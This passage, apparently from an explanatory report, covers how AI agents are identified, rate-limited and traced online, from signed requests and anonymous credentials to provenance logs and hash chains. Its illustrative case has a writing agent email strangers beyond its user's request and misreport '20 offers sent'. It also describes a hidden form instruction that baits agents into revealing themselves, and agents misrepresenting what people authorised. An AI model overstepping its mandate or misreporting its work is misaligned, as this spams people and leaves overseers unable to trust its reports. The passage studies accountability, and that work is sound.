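Signature: sig1=:jdq0...:
```

"Signature-Agent" gives the location of the key directory. "Signature-Input" lists the signed parts: the wholesaler's domain ("@authority"), the type of request ("@method"), the page ("@path") and the Signature-Agent field itself. The signature is valid for one minute from 10:00 UTC on 2 November 2026. "keyid" is a fingerprint of the public key, and "Signature" contains the signature itself, shortened here.

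The wholesaler fetches the directory, finds the key with that fingerprint and checks the signature against the request it received. If the signature is valid, the wholesaler can attribute the request to the directory at agent.example. It can keep a copy of the directory for later requests, but it must store each key together with the directory that supplied it. Otherwise an attacker could get the wholesaler to store a key from the attacker's own directory, then sign a request with that key while naming agent.example. The wholesaler would then wrongly attribute the request to agent.example.

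In August 2025 Willison captured a real request from ChatGPT's agent whose signature covered the same four parts and was valid for an hour.

The draft also allows an agent to sign much less. If the signature covers the wholesaler's domain but not the page or the type of request, anyone who observes the request can reuse the signature for other requests to that site until it expires. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours, while Cloudflare's guidance, according to Rijo, is about a minute. The signature also doesn't cover the text of a posted comment unless the agent adds a fingerprint of the text and signs that too. Meunier and Major made this optional because most automated requests only fetch pages, but the text matters most to someone trying to trace a flood of comments.

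If a thief copies the private key, the service can only remove the matching public key from its directory. Websites may keep accepting the thief's signatures until their stored copies of the directory expire, which takes up to a day in the draft's example.

A valid signature proves only that someone with a key from the directory signed the request. Meunier and Major stress that it doesn't establish who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether anyone authorised the request. Browserbase, which provides browsers for agents, overstated what a signature can show when it announced that Web Bot Auth would let it "assert the good intentions" of its customers' agents.

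### Who signs and who checks

Several large companies had adopted Web Bot Auth by November 2026, although it was still a draft. An IETF working group took it on only in September, and the current version expires on 5 March 2027.

According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting*, the cloud browser signs its requests, and Akamai, Cloudflare, HUMAN and Vercel verify the signatures automatically. These companies host websites or filter their traffic. At launch, the browser couldn't log in to websites, so its signatures didn't cover anything an agent did through an ordinary account.

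Google's *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)* explains that only some of Google's agents use Web Bot Auth and that those agents don't sign every request. It advises websites to keep checking IP addresses and reverse DNS as well. Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore, a service for running agents, signs browser traffic with one key for the whole service, though Rijo reports that Amazon plans separate keys for customers. Visa and Mastercard have built their schemes for recognising shopping agents on Web Bot Auth, according to Cloudflare's *Securing agentic commerce*.

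In most of these cases, the signature identifies a service with many customers. Cloudflare's *Bot Information for ChatGPT agent*, an entry in its public directory of bots, lists OpenAI as the operator and classifies the agent as one end users can control. If a website gets two signed requests from chatgpt.com, it can't tell from the signatures whether they came from one user or two.

### "I am an AI agent"

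An agent can also announce itself, for example by writing "I'm an AI agent" in the subject line. This is easy and lets recipients filter such messages or read them with different expectations. A label is more useful if it also identifies the operator, although some readers of the AI Village's signed emails still blamed Anthropic.

A label can't prove whether a message came from an AI, because a person can add one and an agent can leave it out. If Bob filters out every message labelled as coming from an AI, he blocks only the agents that disclosed what they were, which gives their operators a reason to drop the label. A spammer can omit the label even where the law requires it. Tenner complained of the same incentive on the web, claiming that its rules made it declare itself in everything it posted and that websites refused it just as they refused undeclared bots.

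IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), another draft, describes a machine-readable version of the label. An agent's operator would publish a card stating the agent's identity, its purpose and how many requests to expect from it. A website could compare the card with the agent's behaviour, but the card is still the operator's own description of the agent.

A mail provider could make labels more reliable by adding them itself. If Alice's agent uses a delegated token that names the agent, the provider knows that an agent is sending the email. It could say so in a header covered by the DKIM signature, so Bob wouldn't have to rely only on the agent to identify itself. Email that an agent sends through Alice's own browser session would still have no label from the provider.

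Some websites try to expose undeclared agents instead. The second letter to Schneier describes a survey of Lemmy, a network of independently run discussion sites. Of 257 sites that required an application to join, eight had supposedly put an instruction for machines, hidden or visible, in the form. The largest, lemmy.ml, told bots to ignore the questions and enter the answer to 24+24. A person would skip this, but an agent that followed the instruction would answer 48 and reveal itself. The sender admitted that the trick works only on naive models, so an applicant who passes may still be an agent, just as an unlabelled email may come from one.

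### How a reputation builds up

A verified identity lets recipients keep a record of a sender's behaviour, though it doesn't show whether the sender is honest. Google's ceiling on spam reports relies on such a record. Without checks like DMARC, a spammer could forge Alice's domain, benefit from her good record and leave her with the complaints. The same checks keep forged messages from counting towards a mail provider's limit on a whole domain, such as PawLogic's.

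The recipient can then base limits on the sender's record. Suppose a mail provider lets a new domain send its users 50 messages a day and doubles the allowance after each week with few complaints. After six good weeks, the domain may send 3,200 a day. If the owner starts spamming and the provider blocks the domain, the owner can register another one but must start again at 50 a day. Over the next six weeks, the new domain can send at most 22,050 messages, while the old one could have sent 134,400.

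The penalty works only if the old record was worth keeping. Meunier and Major acknowledge that an agent can abandon one web address and set up another. A patient spammer can also build up records for several domains in advance.

Websites that verify signatures can count requests by key directory. Akamai's *Redefine Trust with Web Bot Authentication* lists what Akamai's customers can do with a verified bot: allow it, challenge it, slow it down or block it. But if thousands of people use the same agent service, one abusive user can ruin the service's record for everyone. Biometric Update's *Cloudflare, Tools for Humanity propose identity framework for AI agent access* relays Cloudflare's comparison with Ezra, a personal assistant who runs errands for four clients. If a bank catches one client guessing passwords through Ezra, it can only ban Ezra, which also locks out the other three.

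Cloudflare and Tools for Humanity, the company behind the identity system World ID, proposed a remedy in November 2026. Websites would choose among four levels of user identification, depending on the risk:

| Level | What the website can recognise | What it can limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The agent service | Everyone using the service |
| Session | Requests from one running copy of the agent | That session |
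| Account | The same user in later sessions | That user |
| Unique | The same person everywhere, for example by a government ID | That person, whichever agent they use |

Bob's wholesaler could let anyone's agent browse but require the account level to place orders. A website would also report abusive users to the agent's operator, who would have to act on the reports, much as mail providers act on spam reports. Cloudflare plans to require evidence that an operator acts on these reports before giving it verified status, but hasn't announced a date. Both companies sell identity or security products, so they would profit if websites adopted the scheme.

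Cloudflare already offers a narrower version. *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Cloudflare's customers can act against a single account without blocking everyone else who uses the same agent. The website identifies the account by a *hashed user ID*, a scrambled version of the user's identifier.

### Small senders and anonymous ones

If a few large companies run these checks, they may decide which agents can use the web. Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* welcomes the signatures but objects to the programme Cloudflare built on them. To get onto Cloudflare's list of trusted agents, an operator has to apply, comply with its policy and generate enough traffic. Cloudflare removes agents whose traffic drops off. This favours large services over a hobbyist whose agent makes ten requests a week, however well it behaves.

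Email reputation systems can be just as hard on small senders. If a shop sends 100 emails a month and one recipient reports it out of spite, its complaint rate is 1 per cent, more than three times Google's ceiling. The same report would barely change the rate of a company that sends 100,000.

Defenders of Web Bot Auth can reply that the protocol itself needs no gatekeeper. Anyone with a domain can publish a key, and any website can check it without asking Cloudflare or having dealt with the sender before. Meunier and Major also say that a missing signature is no evidence of bad intent. Small operators may be worse off without the protocol, since some large websites already block agents altogether. Tiago Sada of Tools for Humanity gave Amazon and JPMorgan Chase as examples.

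This defends the protocol well, but the lists less well. A website that leaves filtering to Cloudflare will probably rely on Cloudflare's categories, so a hobbyist's valid signature may make little difference. Websites and mail providers could reduce the harm by setting a small starting allowance, like the one for new accounts, and asking for a verified identity only above it. A hobbyist would rarely reach the limit, but a single sender would need a record before it could cause a flood. Limits per recipient would still be necessary against a Sybil attack.

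Anonymous users are harder to accommodate. Meunier and Major say their protocol is the wrong choice for an agent that doesn't want to identify itself. A lasting pseudonym is one compromise. Fortune (2026) describes a Cloudflare service that gives users a permanent web address as an identity for their agents, with an option to remain pseudonymous. Alice could build up a good record there without giving her legal name, but websites could still connect everything her agents did under that address. A source who writes to a journalist once has no record and good reasons not to start one, so they would need a proof that reveals no identity at all.

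## Limiting senders without identifying them

Suppose a newspaper accepts tips through a form on its website and wants to take at most three a day from any one sender, so that agents can't flood it. To enforce that limit, it has to recognise a sender who comes back. Requiring an account or a signed request would make this possible, but it would also leave a record that links a source's tips to each other and perhaps to the source. The newspaper only needs to know whether the person or agent now writing has already sent three tips that day.

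An *anonymous credential* lets a sender prove that it is below a rate limit without revealing anything else. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, wants websites to learn only whether a user is below the limit (Mozilla, 2026).

### Single-use tokens

*Privacy Pass*, developed in 2018, is the most widely used system of this kind. It was designed so that users of Tor, an anonymity network, would face fewer of Cloudflare's CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to keep bots out.

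The sender's software generates a random number, disguises it by mixing in a second random number, and sends the result to an issuer. The issuer checks whatever it requires, such as a login, and signs the disguised number. The software then removes the disguise, which leaves a valid signature on the original number. The number and its signature form a token that works once. The newspaper checks the signature and confirms that the number hasn't been used before. The issuer never saw the original number, so it can't tell whose token this was, even if it and the newspaper share their records.

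The issuer enforces the limit by restricting how many tokens each user gets. For AI agents, Cloudflare suggests in *Anonymous credentials* (2025) that the company running the agents vouch for its users, who might each get 100 tokens an hour. The technology can handle heavy traffic. Cloudflare reports in *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) that its systems process billions of tokens a day, mainly for services that hide people's IP addresses.

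Privacy Pass is less suitable for agents that visit many sites. The issuer has to sign every token separately, and a user can't safely use the same token at two sites because the sites could link the visits. If an agent starts to misbehave, the issuer also can't revoke its remaining tokens.

### Three uses from one credential

*Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials Cryptography* (Yun, Wood and Faz-Hernandez, 2026) specifies a scheme called ARC, in which an agent visits the issuer once and gets a credential it can use many times. The agent's software generates a secret number m and sends the issuer a disguised version. The issuer certifies it without seeing m, and the software removes the disguise to obtain the credential. The agent can use the credential N times in each *context*, a public label that the site chooses. If the newspaper's label is its web address plus the date, the agent can send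 N messages a day there, and another N at every other site that accepts the credential.

For each message, the agent picks a number n from 0 to N − 1 that it hasn't yet used in this context and computes a tag:

tag = T / (m + n)

T is a point on an elliptic curve, a mathematical structure common in cryptography, and both sides calculate it from the context. Dividing by m + n means multiplying T by the inverse of m + n. The agent sends the tag with a freshly disguised copy of its certificate and a *zero-knowledge proof*. The proof shows, without revealing m or n, that the issuer certified m, that n is in the permitted range and that the agent calculated the tag correctly. The newspaper accepts the message only if the proof is valid and the tag is not on its list of used tags.

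A toy version with N = 3 and m = 20 shows how the newspaper catches a fourth message. It uses arithmetic that starts again from 0 after 100, where the inverse of 20 is 96 because 20 × 96 = 1,920, which is 1 more than a multiple of 101.

| Message | n | m + n | Tag | Valid proof? | Tag already used? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 20 | 96T | Yes | No | Accepted |
| Second | 1 | 21 | 77T | Yes | No | Accepted |
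| Third | 2 | 22 | 23T | Yes | No | Accepted |
| Fourth, repeating n = 0 | 0 | 20 | 96T | Yes | Yes | Refused |
| Fourth, with n = 3 | 3 | 23 | 22T | No | No | Refused |

To send a fourth message, the agent must either repeat a tag or use a number outside the range, for which it can't produce a valid proof. If it repeats the first tag, the newspaper learns that the first and fourth messages came from the same credential, but not whose it was. An agent that stays within its limit gives the newspaper three tags that look unrelated.

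Checking an ARC proof requires the issuer's private key, so the newspaper would have to issue the credentials itself or share a key with the issuer. Cloudflare notes that a credential it issued would work only at sites behind Cloudflare. The messages stay unlinkable even if the issuer and the site are the same organisation.

### The assumption that sank ARC

ARC's security depends on the *discrete logarithm* problem being hard. Multiplying T by 96 is easy, but someone who sees only T and the result must not be able to work out the 96. Anyone could try all the possibilities in the toy version, but a real system has around 2²⁵⁶ of them, and nobody knows a practical way for an ordinary computer to find the right one. The tags also need a somewhat stronger assumption, that tags made from the same m look unrelated to anyone who doesn't know m.

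A large quantum computer could solve the problem. From the three tags above, it would recover 96, 77 and 23, whose inverses are 20, 21 and 22. Inverses this close together almost certainly come from one credential, and since m is the same everywhere, the method would also link messages across sites. Patton (2026) presented this attack to the IETF's Privacy Pass working group in May, in *Late binding with PQ privacy* ("PQ" stands for post-quantum). He thinks such computers could exist as early as 2029. Sites have to store tags to detect repeats, so a source who sent a tip today could lose their anonymity years later.

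Privacy Pass tokens don't have this weakness. Although a quantum computer could forge new tokens, it couldn't link old ones to their users, because the disguise hides the number perfectly. Patton described a possible repair for ARC that gives the same protection, but the computation it requires grows in proportion to N, which makes it impractical for high limits.

The working group adopted ARC in October 2025. It stopped work on ARC on 22 July 2026 because it had found no attractive version that would stay unlinkable, according to the IETF's history of *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials* (Faz Hernandez, Yun and Wood, 2026). The drafts expired on 3 September.

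### Credits and self-incriminating messages

*Anonymous Credit Tokens*, or ACT, put a hidden balance of credits in the credential. The agent proves that it has enough credits for a request, and the site returns a new credential with the credits for that request deducted. The site never learns the balance. It can require more credits for suspicious requests, or cut an agent off by not returning a credential. The agent has to wait for each new credential before its next request, whereas ARC allows several requests at once. The quantum attack on privacy doesn't work against ACT, although a quantum computer could forge credits.

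*Rate-limiting nullifiers*, which came out of work on the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, expose a sender's secret key if they send too many messages. Each member of a group has a key, which is a number, and in each period the member's software picks a new line that crosses the vertical axis at that number. Every message reveals one point on the line. A single point doesn't reveal the key, but if a member sends two messages in the same period, anyone who sees both can calculate the line and find where it crosses the axis.

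Suppose the secret is 7 and today's line is y = 7 + 5x. The first message reveals the point (2, 17). If the member sends a second message that reveals (4, 27), anyone can calculate the slope, (27 − 17)/(4 − 2) = 5, and then the secret, 17 − 5 × 2 = 7. The group can use the secret to expel the member and take any deposit they paid. Real systems use far larger numbers, and some versions allow more than one message per period.

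| Scheme | What it counts | What the site learns from a permitted message | What happens on overuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy Pass | Single-use tokens | An issuer approved the sender | The site refuses a spent token |
| ARC | Uses in each context | The sender has a credential with uses left | The site refuses, and a repeated tag links two messages |
| ACT | Credits | The sender's balance covers the price | The sender can't prove a sufficient balance |
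| Rate-limiting nullifiers | Messages per period | A member of the group sent it | The sender's secret becomes public |

### What the checks cost

Cloudflare measured how long a server takes to issue and check credentials, and the table scales those times to 1,000 messages. Privacy Pass has two kinds of token, one that anyone can check and one that only the holder of the issuer's key can check.

| Scheme | Issuing | Checking | Total server time |
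|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy Pass, checked with the issuer's key | 99 ms | 57 ms | 156 ms |
| Privacy Pass, checked by anyone | 2,690 ms | 37 ms | 2,727 ms |
| ARC | 1.3 ms | 740 ms | 741 ms |
| ACT | 0.3 ms | 1,785 ms | 1,785 ms |

ARC and ACT avoid almost all the work of issuing credentials, but each check takes more computation. That would hardly matter to a newspaper with a few thousand tips a day, but Cloudflare's privacy proxies handle millions of requests a second. At one million a second, checking ACT credentials would keep about 1,800 processor cores busy, compared with 57 for the less computationally demanding form of Privacy Pass.

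Cloudflare timed ARC before its designers added the proof that n is in range, so the finished version would have been slower and would have sent more data. With a limit of 1,000, each message needs 1,647 bytes of proof and related data, according to the formula in the specification. Cloudflare measured 288 bytes for ARC without the range proof and 1,867 bytes for ACT.

ACT has since replaced ARC in some of its intended roles. *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Credit Tokens* (Schlesinger and Meunier, 2026) describes how servers would issue and accept the credits. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) proposes anonymous credentials for bots and agents. Its April draft relied on ARC, but the July version uses ACT. Both proposals are still drafts, and Rescorla and Barnes warn that theirs has had no significant security analysis.

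### Who hands out the credentials

A limit of three messages per credential does little to stop a spammer who can get a thousand credentials. Anonymous credentials therefore rely on the issuer to prevent this Sybil attack, and sites have to trust that it does. Cloudflare points out that an AI company that vouches for its users would risk its reputation by vouching too freely. But the company may also earn money from busy agents, as PawLogic does when iLands agents spend tokens.

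Mozilla's proposal, Private Access Control Tokens (PACT), would let many organisations vouch for users. A phone company, a VPN provider or any website where the user has an account could issue an *endorsement*, which the user's browser would exchange for a credential at the site it visits. An agent could carry its user's credentials, or its operator could vouch for it. TechSpot lists Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and Shopify as Mozilla's partners.

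PACT, whose design is still a sketch, hides which organisation vouched for a user, because a list of someone's subscriptions would help to identify them. A site must therefore give every newcomer the same starting allowance. If it accepts both paid subscriptions and free accounts, the allowance has to be low enough to limit spammers who open free accounts in bulk. The site can raise it later for credentials with a good record. Mozilla also wants sites to learn how much abuse comes in total from the users each organisation vouches for, using encrypted reports that don't expose individuals.

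Charging for credentials limits senders less than the price suggests, because one credential can be used at many sites. Rescorla and Barnes mention $100 as a possible price. If a $100 credential allows 100 messages a day at each of 1,000 sites, its owner can send 100,000 messages on the first day for a tenth of a cent each. By the earlier estimate, each unwanted message costs its recipient 50 cents. Sites can reduce the total by sharing one limit. A mail provider can also limit first messages per recipient, since it knows the recipient even when the sender is anonymous.

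Lending is difficult to prevent because a credential is only data. With ARC, copying a credential doesn't increase the allowance at any single site, since the copies produce the same tags, which soon collide. But a spammer could buy credentials from a thousand people who never write to the newspaper and send it 3,000 tips a day. The sellers would risk little, because nobody could trace the messages to them.

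### Stopping a sender nobody can name

Suppose one of the newspaper's tips is a threat. If the sender had used an ordinary account, the newspaper could close it and tell the police which one it was. With ARC, neither the newspaper nor the issuer can determine which credential the message came from, and the newspaper can't stop the sender from using the day's two remaining messages.

ACT lets the newspaper withhold a sender's next credential, but only if it recognises the threat before returning that credential. It could wait until an editor has read each tip, but then honest sources would have to wait too. A complaint that arrives a week later comes too late, because the newspaper can no longer tell which credential belongs to that sender. The spam reports that Gmail uses to judge senders would have the same problem.

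Rescorla and Barnes accept that their system can limit a bot's requests but can't support a list of banned bots or an audit of what one bot did, and that it makes patterns such as password guessing harder to notice. Cloudflare describes the choice as "decentralized, anonymous, accountable — pick two". If a system accepted credentials from any issuer and kept users anonymous, a blocked sender could start again with a new credential.

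The anonymity has limits. A site may still recognise a sender by IP address, cookies or the timing of requests. A dishonest issuer could give each user a credential made with a different key, so that the key identifies the user. If only one person uses the newspaper's form on a given day, the newspaper can easily guess that the day's three tips came from the same source.

### One credential per person

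*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes limiting the supply of credentials by giving them only to people. An issuer would give each eligible person at most one. A state, for example, could offer one to everybody with a tax number. Holders could prove to a website that they are people without revealing who they are. The proposal relies on AI systems being unable to pass as people offline or break modern cryptography.

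The credential gives its holder a different pseudonym at each service. A forum could recognise a returning member and allow one account per credential, but neither the issuer nor other services could connect that account to anything else the person did. This is less private than ARC, since the forum can link a member's posts, but it lets the forum ban someone permanently without knowing their name. The risk of a ban also gives people a reason not to rent out their credentials, at least for services they use themselves.

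Adler and colleagues want several issuers, so that no single organisation controls access. But a person might then get a credential from each of five issuers. If the forum accepted all five and allowed ten posts a day for each, that person could post 50 times a day.

The paper lists four risks: unequal access, loss of free expression if people doubt the system's privacy, too much power for issuers and services, and attacks or errors. Someone without a tax number, for instance, would need another issuer or lose access to sites that required the credential. Cloudflare has a similar concern about anonymous credentials in general, that websites may start to demand a proof once they can ask for one. Cloudflare suggests stopping if people can no longer reach the web with a device and browser they built themselves.

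Cloudflare also argues that websites shouldn't focus on separating humans from bots, because they may welcome some bots and want to block some humans. A personhood credential would admit a human spammer and exclude a useful agent that had none. If people could lend their credentials to their agents, useful agents would get in, but the credential would no longer show that a person had written the message. It could still limit how many messages were sent if all of a person's agents had to share one allowance.

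## Logs that record who caused an action

Anonymous credentials are designed to keep a website from finding out who sent a message. But when someone complains about an agent's email, the company that runs the agent has to find out which agent sent it and for whom. It can do this by keeping a *provenance log*, which links each action to the agent, the instruction and the authority behind it.

Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) reviewed 89 sources in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* and argued that people should be able to trace every consequential action to a person, confirm that it stayed within what that person delegated, and contest it afterwards. They found few documented deployments that reliably meet all three conditions.

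### One unwanted email, five logs

Suppose Alice and her colleague Carl share the bookshop's agents. At 10:00 Alice asks the planning agent to offer a first edition to 20 past customers. The planning agent picks 20 names from the customer list and passes them to a writing agent, which writes the emails and sends them with a mail tool. The tool delivers the emails to the shop's mail provider through one account that all the agents use.

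Three of the customers have no email address on file. The writing agent replaces them with three book collectors it finds online, including Bob, and reports, "20 offers sent." Bob has never heard of the shop, and he complains.

| Whose log | What it contains | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's chat history | Her request | The recipients |
| Planning agent | Her request, the 20 names, the report "20 offers sent" | Bob |
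| Writing agent | The job, the web search that found Bob, the text of his email | Alice, unless the planning agent passed her name on |
| Mail tool | The writing agent's call, Bob's address, the time, the message ID | The reason for the email |
| Mail provider | The shop's account, Bob's address, the time, the message ID | The agent and the employee |

An investigator can work up from the bottom of the table. The message ID on Bob's email leads to the provider's entry and then to the mail tool's, which names the writing agent. The writing agent's log identifies the job, and the planning agent's log connects that job to Alice. This works only if the logs share identifiers, such as the message ID and a job number.

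Now suppose the shop keeps only the writing agent's report and deletes the rest of its log after each job. Carl had a similar job running at the same time. The mail tool's log still shows that the writing agent wrote to Bob at 10:03. But the planning agent's log contains two jobs that both ended with "20 offers sent", and Bob's name is in neither. Nobody can tell whether the writing agent sent the email for Alice or for Carl, or that it chose Bob by itself. If the agents had used delegated tokens with an "act" entry, the provider could at least have logged Alice's name.

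*SARC* (Besanson, 2026), a proposed design for enforcing rules while agents run, describes a related problem called *attribution dilution*. As work passes through more agents, each action may still have a name attached, but its connection to the person who started the work becomes obscure. The design therefore requires the planning agent's log to include the writing agent's full records, not a summary, attached to the job that caused them. The log then forms a tree with Alice's request at the root.

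### The fields of a useful record

Each action in Besanson's design carries an *attribution tuple*, a list of six items:

α = ⟨P, planner, executor, tool, auth, C_eval⟩

P is the chain from the person who made the request to the agent that acted. The planner is the agent that selected the action, and the executor is the agent that called the tool. "auth" is the authority that everyone in the chain had in common at that moment. C_eval lists the rules the system checked and the result of each check.

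The tuple doesn't include the time, and Besanson records the outcome separately, alongside the tuple. It also has no field for the operator, which an outsider would need if the record ever left the company. The complete record of Bob's email below adds these three items, along with Alice's request and the identifiers that connect the logs:

```
{
  "time": "2026-11-02T10:03:20Z",
  "operator": "bookshop.example",
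  "job": "J-118",
  "request": "Offer the first edition to 20 past customers",
  "chain": ["alice", "planning-agent", "writing-agent"],
  "planner": "writing-agent",
  "executor": "writing-agent",
  "tool": "mail.send",
  "recipient": "bob@collector.example",
  "authority": "send up to 20 emails until 10:15",
  "rules_checked": [
    {"rule": "max 20 emails per job", "result": "pass (18 of 20)"}
  ],
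  "outcome": "accepted by mail.example",
  "message_id": "8f3c@bookshop.example"
}
```

The planner here is the writing agent, because it chose to write to Bob. For an email to one of the 17 past customers, the planner would be the planning agent. The shop can use this difference to identify which agent to fix.

The record also shows that the agent was technically authorized to send the email, but that the email fell outside Alice's request. Only the 20-email limit appears under "rules_checked", so nothing checked whether Bob was a past customer. Besanson wrote a program that can find such gaps by comparing a log with a list of declared rules, without access to the model or its prompts. It could catch this one only if the shop had declared "past customers only" as a rule. In 50 simulated runs of a purchasing task, with 1,000 orders each, the program found no discrepancies. But the simulation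 was built to produce complete logs, so this result is weak evidence about the logs of real agents.

A missing log field can make a rule impossible to check. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) allows three answers to whether an agent followed a rule: it complied, it violated the rule, or the log doesn't contain enough information to tell. Suppose the shop requires a person to approve every email to a stranger. If its log has no field for approvals, nobody can tell from the log whether the agents complied, however many entries it has.

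Failed attempts belong in the log too. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that tries to send an email, runs into a policy check, rewrites the text and gets a person's approval on the second try. If the log contains only the sent email, an auditor can't tell whether the agent followed the rules from the start or kept trying until a version got through.

### Two measures of attribution

Nian and colleagues define two measures of how well a log connects actions to people. *Attribution completeness* is the share of actions for which the log preserves the whole chain:

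attribution completeness = actions with a complete chain / all relevant actions

*Attribution chain depth* is the average number of links that an auditor can recover, starting with whoever carried out the action and working back towards the person:

attribution chain depth = total links recovered / all relevant actions

The count stops at the first gap in the log. If the log includes the writing agent and Alice but not the planning agent between them, the count includes only the writing agent.

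The following table applies the measures to four actions from an imperfect log of Alice's job. For simplicity, only agents and people count as links.

| Action | True chain | Names in the log | Links recovered | Complete? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up customers | Planning agent, Alice | Planning agent, Alice | 2 of 2 | Yes |
| Email to a past customer | Writing agent, planning agent, Alice | All three | 3 of 3 | Yes |
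| Web search for collectors | Writing agent, planning agent, Alice | Writing agent, planning agent | 2 of 3 | No |
| Email to Bob | Writing agent, planning agent, Alice | Writing agent, Alice | 1 of 3 | No |

Two of the four chains are complete, so attribution completeness is 50 per cent. The log preserves 2 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 8 links, so the depth is 8/4 = 2. The true chains average 11/4 = 2.75 links.

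Depth is hard to interpret by itself. A depth of 2 would be perfect for a company whose agents never delegate, but poor for one whose work passes through five agents. Completeness is easier to compare, but it counts all actions equally, so a log that is 99 per cent complete may be missing the emails that people complain about. Both measures require knowing the true chain. Researchers can know it in an experiment, but after a real incident, investigators are often still trying to find it out.

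Nian and colleagues don't report a value of either measure for any system. They offer three other kinds of evidence, all from tools they built themselves. First, their scanner produced 617 security warnings, 269 of them critical, in six well-known open-source agent projects. These warnings concern problems such as tools that accept unchecked input from a model, so they are only indirect evidence about logs. Many may also be false alarms. A later version of the scanner, run on OpenClaw, automatically classified 615 of its 680 warnings as likely false positives.

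The second test, of a program called Aegis, is more relevant. Aegis examines each tool call before it runs and writes a protected log entry. It blocked all 48 attacks the researchers had prepared and wrongly flagged 1.2 per cent of 500 harmless calls. It typically added 8.3 milliseconds to a call, which is negligible next to the 1 to 30 seconds a model usually takes to respond. Aegis records who made each call and in which session, but not the full chain of delegation. For Bob's email, it would have identified the writing agent but perhaps not Alice.

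In the third experiment, the team tried to identify agents from their text alone, for cases where no log survives. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that they never fully audited any deployed system.

### Making changes visible

The shop might be tempted to edit its log after Bob complains. A *hash chain* can make such edits detectable. It uses a *hash function* H, which turns any data into a short fingerprint. Each entry's fingerprint also depends on the one before it:

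h(i) = H(h(i−1), entry i)

In a toy version, H multiplies the previous fingerprint by 10, adds the new entry, and takes the remainder after division by 97. The entries are numbers, and the first fingerprint starts from 0. The table shows what happens if someone changes the second entry from 30 to 31.

| Entry | Original | Fingerprint | Altered | New fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
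| 2 | 30 | 53 | 31 | 54 |
| 3 | 7 | 52 | 7 | 62 |
| 4 | 41 | 76 | 41 | 79 |

The change alters every later fingerprint, so anyone who noted the original final value of 76 can detect it. With the toy function, a forger could easily adjust another entry to get back to 76. Aegis uses a function called SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to do this.

Checking one entry in a long chain is slow because an auditor who trusts only the latest fingerprint has to recompute every fingerprint from that entry onwards, perhaps a million of them. A *Merkle tree* makes the check faster. To build one, the shop computes a fingerprint for each entry, combines the fingerprints in pairs to get half as many, and repeats this until only one remains, the *root*.

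Suppose an auditor wants to check the fifth of eight entries. The auditor computes its fingerprint and combines it with the sixth entry's, then combines the result with the fingerprint for entries 7 and 8, and finally with the one for entries 1 to 4. If this gives the known root, the fifth entry is genuine. The shop supplies only three fingerprints, and each doubling of the log adds one more. A million entries need about 20, because 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, and at 32 bytes each the proof takes 640 bytes. Bob could therefore check the entry about his own email without seeing anyone else's.

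### What an intact log can't prove

Neither structure reveals an action that nobody logged. If the writing agent had emailed Bob through a browser instead of the mail tool, the tool would have made no entry, and its chain would still be intact. The shop might notice the missing entry by comparing its log with its provider's, for example if the provider counted 21 emails and the shop's log contained only 20.

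The structures also preserve entries whether or not they are true. If the writing agent describes Bob as a past customer, the hash chain only shows that nobody has changed the description since. The agents in *Agents of Chaos* misrepresented what people had authorised, so letting an agent write the only account of its own actions is risky. It is better for the mail tool to write the entry, because it can copy the recipient and the time from the request it carried out. The tool still depends on other sources for the name of the person who asked.

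Protecting the log later doesn't make its earlier entries reliable. Nian and colleagues point out that a digital signature added in December can't show whether someone had already altered the November entries.

A log that only the shop holds is also weak evidence in a dispute about the shop. To hide Bob's email, the shop could delete the entry and recompute all the later fingerprints, which takes a computer seconds for a log of this size. Nian and colleagues rank signed logs above hash chains because outsiders can verify signed logs without relying on the original system. But if the shop holds the signing key, it can also sign the altered log, and an auditor will find no inconsistency.

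An outside witness makes this much harder. Suppose the shop sends its latest root every hour to another organisation, which adds the time and countersigns it. After 11:00, the shop can no longer change the 10:03 entry without contradicting the witness's copy of the root. The root doesn't disclose any of the shop's mail. The shop could still alter an entry before the next hourly deadline, or give two witnesses different roots and hope the witnesses never compare them. It could also destroy the whole log. The root would prove that the log had existed, but restoring it would require a full outside copy. A second organisation would then hold the shop's private mail.

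A witness like this confirms only that the log existed in a certain form at a certain time. The mail provider can confirm more, because it handled the email. If the provider countersigns a statement that it accepted message 8f3c for Bob at 10:03, the shop can't plausibly deny sending the message. The provider still can't confirm that Alice asked for it.

### How many organisations can trace their agents

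The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that promotes security in cloud computing, reports in *Securing Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) that only 28 per cent of survey respondents could reliably trace agents' actions to a human or system in all the environments where the agents ran. *The Visibility Gap in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), also from the Alliance, gives the remaining answers: 46 per cent could do it in some environments, 9 per cent couldn't do it at all, and 16 per cent were unsure.

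According to the Cloud Security Alliance's press release (2026), 285 IT and security professionals answered the survey online in September and October 2025. The 28 per cent therefore represents about 80 people. Strata Identity, which sells software for managing the identities of people and agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questionnaire. The Alliance's own analysts interpreted the results.

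Strata benefits if companies believe they have a tracing problem, but the figure could also be too high, because respondents were judging their own organisations and weren't asked to trace an actual email. The wording "a human or system" is also easy to satisfy, since the bookshop could answer yes if it traced Bob's email to the writing agent but not to Alice. In the same survey, 45 per cent had end-to-end tracing of agents' sessions and 43 per cent had audit logs that recorded context, so some organisations evidently had such tools without being able to trace actions everywhere.

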